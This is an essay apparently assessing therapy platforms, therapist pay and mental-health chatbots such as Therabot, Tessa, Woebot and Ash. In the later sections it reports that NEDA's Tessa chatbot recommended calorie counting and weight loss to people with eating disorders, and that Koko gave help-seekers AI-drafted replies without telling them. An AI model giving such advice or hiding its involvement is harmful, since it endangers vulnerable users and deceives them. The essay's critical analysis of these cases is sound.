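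That last criticism applies to some companies more than others. If an employer pays a platform a fixed fee for its whole staff, the platform saves money whenever an employee gives up looking for a therapist. A company that sells weekly subscriptions loses money when a client leaves. Huber and colleagues argue that therapists are under pressure to answer messages quickly because these companies need clients to renew. The first model can therefore harm therapists by leaving them with fewer clients, and the second by keeping them constantly on call.

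Cotton's best public example is from February 2024, when BBC Radio 4's *File on 4* investigated digital companies that provide counseling to large workforces through employers' schemes, and interviewed her among others. According to Cotton (2025), the largest professional body then suspended one platform pending an investigation. A suspension is not a finding of guilt, and it is little evidence of what the company intended. Cotton wants regulators to protect therapists as well as clients, including therapists' freedom to organize.

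Jumanah Younis, a therapist who reviewed the book for Radical Philosophy in *Psycho-platforms* (2026), largely agrees with Cotton, wishing only that she had demanded less work as well as better work. Younis is not a detached reader, since Downes, in *UBER Therapy Book Launch*, lists the two as speakers at the same event for the book. But her review contains some of the best evidence that platforms did not create the hardship. Cotton's 2024 survey covered therapists generally, not only those on platforms, and found that 14% of respondents relied on income-based benefits and 30% saw no future in the profession. Younis, who works in private practice, has had to take hospitality shifts to make ends meet, and writes that the profession has long depended on people with inherited wealth or "a rich husband".

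This also weakens the comparison in Zeavin's column. A platform pays less per hour than a full private practice, but many therapists don't have one. A therapist with six clients and a lease may be choosing between bar work and platform work at £18 an hour, the lowest British rate Cotton heard of.

Cotton's own history makes the state partly responsible. In 2008 the National Health Service began a large program for anxiety and depression that came to rely on short, standardized courses of cognitive behavioral therapy, mostly online. She argues that this made therapy easier to automate and prepared the way for private platforms. If so, the companies took over a model that public officials had built to treat more people at a lower cost. Companies design pay ladders like Joan's deliberately, but their motive may be the ordinary commercial one of getting longer hours from contractors. Cotton's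 summary offers no internal document or testimony that anyone meant to shame them.

### Do platforms cause the bad conditions?

Platforms profit from conditions they did not create. Some therapists will accept $25 an hour because clinics are overloaded, salaries are low, childcare is lacking and starting a practice is expensive. But if these conditions fully explained the low pay, every platform should be able to pay about the same, since they all recruit from the same profession.

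In 2020, the platforms that sold to employers and insurers paid at least twice as much as BetterHelp and Talkspace for therapists with the same licenses, and they mostly kept to the standard weekly session. Teladoc, which owns BetterHelp, was one of the better-paying platforms. The history of women's work and the technology were common to both kinds of company, so neither can explain the difference in pay. The most likely cause is the business model. A company that sells unlimited contact for a weekly fee has to hold down the cost of each contact, while one that bills an insurer by the session can pay therapists something closer to the usual rate.

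The pay figures are approximate and come from a small group of therapists, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the explanation is right, though, therapists should gain from the companies' recent move toward insurance. BetterHelp has struggled to add therapists as fast as clients ask for insured sessions, which should strengthen therapists' position further. Insurers do not usually pay by the word, but they bring their own paperwork and limits on treatment, which Philipson complained about in 1993.

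## Whether apps and automation can answer the shortage of care

BetterHelp's trouble adding therapists shows how little a platform can do about a shortage, since it can get more hours from existing therapists but cannot train new ones. To treat many more people, a company needs helpers who are not therapists, or software that works without a human helper. Zeavin's history covers both approaches, and it leads her to distrust the companies that sell the software.

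### A century of promised solutions

Freud was already worried about the shortage in his 1918 speech. There were few analysts, each could treat only a small number of patients, and most of those patients were well-off. He expected society to accept one day that poor people had as much right to help for the mind as to surgery, and he thought the treatment would be free. Zeavin concludes from the speech that treating the general population may mean giving up cherished assumptions about therapy's schedule, place, method and fee.

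In her essay for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), she writes that therapists have since tried to "batch-process patients" with drugs, technology, and short treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. New media kept reviving the same hopes and fears. She told Friedman that teletherapy had been "about to make its grand debut for about a hundred years".

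Earlier predictions that technology would relieve the shortage were disappointed because telephone, radio and video extended the reach of help but still needed a person to give it, and none of them made insurers pay therapists more. Those reasons matter more than the run of failures, which does not prove that the next prediction will fail. Even if technology makes care cheaper to deliver, the price of care may not fall, because a company can keep the saving.

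Zeavin accepts that some services grew very large. Hotlines did so by recruiting new helpers. She trained for hours every week for four months before answering calls on a rape crisis line. Despite her anger over Crisis Text Line's data practices, she also praised the service for recognizing that texting could help teenagers whose parents might overhear a call. About half its users were under 18. It relied on volunteers as well as paid staff, so the technology extended the reach of people who were already available to help or could be trained in months.

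Zeavin's latest known comments on automated care are from the DAIR Institute podcast, in Bender and Hanna's *Beware The Robo-Therapist* (2023), recorded that June. She said that two ideas for helping large numbers of people cheaply or for free emerged in the mid-twentieth century. One was the volunteer or peer, as in Alcoholics Anonymous, and the other was the bot.

Bots are the harder case for Zeavin's historical argument, because software that talks to a patient by itself doesn't need a clinician for each conversation and so might break the pattern. Her main objection to bots is therefore about the kind of care they provide.

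### From ELIZA to auto-intimacy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. In its best-known version, the program imitated a therapist by finding a keyword in what the user had typed and turning the statement into a question or a prompt, without understanding the user's troubles. According to 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum's secretary exchanged two or three messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. He saw other people confide in it too, and he later argued that computers should not do therapy.

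Zeavin calls this kind of care "auto-intimacy", in which a person relates to themselves through a program or a written exercise, with nobody else involved. Her examples in the AI Now essay include a gratitude list, a step count and a course of CBT. A mood tracker works the same way, since the user enters their feelings and the app displays them as a chart. Many of these apps add points and rewards to keep people coming back. With a chatbot, the absence of another person is harder to notice because the program answers in sentences. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* applies her term to current chatbots, comparing them to a journal that talks back. One user found a robot easier to talk to because it let them "pick my own brain".

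The term identifies a real difference between a chatbot and a hotline, but it does not show that the chatbot is worse. People have long got some benefit from diaries and self-help books. Zeavin's essay gives three further reasons to think the chatbot is worse. Patients become responsible for organizing their own care, work that a practitioner used to share. Companies can avoid vetting by labeling their products "wellness." And a product can disappear when the market declines, leaving people without something they relied on.

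In *Is empathy the wrong goal for computational models?*, Zeavin questions whether empathy is good in the first place. Knowing what hurts someone can help a sadist as well as a friend, and people who imagine themselves in another's place may end up attending to themselves. Even a fully empathetic machine would not satisfy her, so she does not add the most common complaint, that machines lack empathy. Weizenbaum thought a helper had to take part in another person's experience of their problems, and the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle holds that all mechanical empathy is false.

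This separates her from many clinicians who share her doubts. One of them, Candido, told Valley News (2026) that an app responds only to the language a person enters and cannot read behavior or emotional reactions. An app that receives only text does have these limits, but so does a therapist who answers letters, and Zeavin defends therapy by letter. She cannot use the objection without giving up much of her argument in *The Distance Cure*.

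### The case for automated care

Zeavin defends therapy by video, so Chantal Meystre's defense of it in a letter does not answer her criticism. The more serious challenge is that most people who need help get none, there are too few clinicians to treat them, and some methods backed by good evidence may not need a clinician at every step.

Tom Insel, a psychiatrist who used to run the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that most people who need care do not receive it. Of those who do, he said, 40% get "minimally acceptable care". He called the status quo "really crappy". On this view, critics are wrong to compare a chatbot with a good therapist, because few of its users had one.

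OpenAI engineers told Insel in the fall of 2025 that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, or 40 to 80 million people, relied on it for mental health support. By comparison, Talkspace's 6,000 or so providers would be treating only 180,000 people if each had 30 clients.

CBT is the treatment most likely to still work when automated. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Berkeley, points out in WBHM's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* that it is structured and has always included homework between sessions, such as gradually facing a feared situation. She thinks chatbots can help if they keep to such methods, under strict ethical limits and in coordination with a real therapist. Her example also weakens Zeavin's first criticism, since a good CBT therapist asks the patient to do a great deal alone. But chatbots used this way would still require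 therapists, so they would not end the shortage.

Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the development of the Dartmouth chatbot Therabot, would go further. Some people will not accept a higher level of care even when offered it. "I'd rather not withhold a resource that they are willing to engage with," he told Stephanie Hepburn on her podcast *CrisisTalk*. Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026) makes the related point that a chatbot can feel less threatening than a stranger. Zeavin has said much the same about hotlines, and a person may speak even more freely when no human is on the other end. Her worry about the data chatbots collect concerns how companies store conversations, and better storage could address it.

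### What the Therabot trial found

The best evidence for automated therapy comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, which composes its own replies. Fortune (2025) and others reported that the trial was the first of its kind for a generative chatbot. Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 American adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist. The table shows the average fall in symptom scores, with each condition measured on its own scale.

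| Condition | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waitlist, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waitlist, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

Therabot's users improved more on every measure. They spent over six hours with it on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. People can feel understood by a program that understands nothing, as some of ELIZA's users did, so that rating is weaker evidence than the fall in symptoms.

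People often seek help when they feel worst and then recover somewhat on their own. The waitlist group shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, which was about half for depression at eight weeks. The rest is probably due to having Therabot, but we cannot tell from the trial which part of having it helped. Participants knew whether they had received the chatbot, so hope and attention may have contributed. The comparison with a waitlist also cannot show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, a volunteer or a workbook.

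For someone who would otherwise wait for care, though, the waitlist is the right comparison. The trial therefore supports the claim that a chatbot can help people the present system does not reach, but not the replacement of therapists with chatbots by employers or insurers.

Therabot also relied on staff, who monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. At that rate of 28 interventions for 106 users, a million users would need about 264,000. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but users will still have suicidal thoughts, and somebody has to be available when they do. An automated service can therefore need far less clinical labor than therapy but still more than its seller wants to pay for.

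### When a chatbot replaces people

In 2023, managers at the National Eating Disorders Association told helpline staff that the helpline would close and that the association would move to a chatbot called Tessa around June 1. The helpline had six paid staff members, a couple of supervisors and up to 200 volunteers. Calls had increased during the pandemic, and the overworked staff had voted to unionize before the announcement.

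A vice president of the association gave another reason, saying that more of the callers were in crisis, which meant more legal liability, and that volunteers were not professionals. The association denied retaliating against the union. Zeavin doubted the point about volunteers because many have a lot of training, but she said she did not know this helpline's policies.

Tessa's developers had found in small studies that people who used it did better than people on a waitlist. Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that the association was taking away volunteers, and that no study had compared Tessa with them. Within days, a woman who had recovered from an eating disorder reported that Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week, counting calories and measuring body fat with calipers. A psychologist got similar answers. The association denied the report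 at first, but took Tessa down after seeing the screenshots.

Tessa was supposed to be limited to a small set of prepared replies. Bender suspected that the company running it had added a language model after the studies. If so, the studies had tested a different product from the one the public received. The episode is good evidence for Zeavin's worry about labor, because a charity gave up a working service for a cheaper one it had not properly tested. It shows little about chatbots in general, and Therabot's results for people at risk of an eating disorder were much better.

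Automation can also assist volunteers rather than replace them. The peer support service Koko offered its volunteers AI-written drafts to edit or send. Bender and Hanna discussed the company's claim that people had consented. The volunteers knew about the AI, but the people asking them for help did not.

### Who uses chatbots, and who sees a professional afterwards

In a poll by KFF, a health policy organization, about three in ten Americans aged 18 to 29 had asked a chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year. A 2026 KFF Health News article on the poll reports that nearly 60% of the adults who had done so did not follow up with a professional. Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why* (2026) reports that roughly one in three adults and nearly 20% of adolescents turn to chatbots for personal guidance, a broader category that may include advice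 about a job or a breakup.

The 60% who did not see a professional fit Zeavin's first charge, since they were managing their problems without a clinician. But the poll does not show that the chatbot kept them away from one. Some may not have needed a clinician, and others may have looked and found nobody. For some of the about 40% who did see a professional, the chatbot may have been the first step.

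Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI tools. This supports the chatbots' defenders, who promised that they would reach people excluded from therapy. It also supports Zeavin's fear that people with less money would get chatbots while others got human therapists. She told Friedman that "access" could become a way of pushing worse care onto communities that were already vulnerable.

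Her fear is most convincing where a chatbot lets an institution avoid paying for something better. KFF Health News noted in 2023 that many therapists refuse insurance because it pays too little, so an insurer might like an app as a cheap and simple alternative to assembling a panel of them. Patients lose a therapist if their insurer offers a chatbot instead, while uninsured people who download one lose nothing. Wysa, another chatbot, has had a safer role in Britain, where OpenMind reported that it supported people while they waited for a human.

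### The wellness label and the law

Zeavin's second charge has held up best. OpenMind explained that mental health apps could avoid regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as long as they did not claim to replace human therapists. The agency loosened its enforcement further in 2020, during the pandemic. If two companies sold nearly the same conversation, only the one that called it treatment would therefore have to prove that it worked.

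Slingshot AI, which has raised $93 million, launched the app Ash in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy". By August 2026 its website was offering round-the-clock emotional support, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). The company may have had several reasons for the change, but the new wording puts Ash in the category Zeavin warned about.

Illinois tried to close this gap in August 2025. Its law bars companies from offering therapy through AI and bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients, though they may use it for administrative work. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Mario Treto Jr., the state's chief professional regulator, said that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, none of which AI could truly replicate. Zeavin would presumably give more weight to ethical responsibility, since an app,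 unlike a licensed therapist, has no license to lose.

The law still depends partly on labels, because it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The company behind Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators that the state had banned specialized apps while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an interest in making this argument, but it had a point. A state can stop a company from advertising a chatbot as a therapist more easily than it can stop people from confiding in one, and someone in Illinois who could no longer open Ash could still describe the same problem to ChatGPT, which most people do not think of as a medical product.

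### The end of Woebot

Woebot, a chatbot that mainly delivered CBT, is the clearest case of a product disappearing, and it complicates Zeavin's argument. Psychologists approved its messages in advance, so it could not improvise as ChatGPT does. It had exchanged messages with more than 1.5 million people by the time OpenMind wrote about it. The company shut the app down on June 30, 2025.

People who relied on the app lost it, as Zeavin had predicted. Human therapists also retire, move away and leave platforms, but under their professional codes they should help patients find other care. A software company that closes an app has no equivalent duty unless a law or contract creates one.

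Regulation, as well as the market, contributed to Woebot's closure. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that it closed mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization was costly and difficult. The company also wanted to use newer language models, which the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate. Zeavin wants products to be properly vetted and to last, but in Woebot's case these aims conflicted. The day after it closed, its users could turn to general chatbots whose makers had never sought FDA approval to treat anyone.
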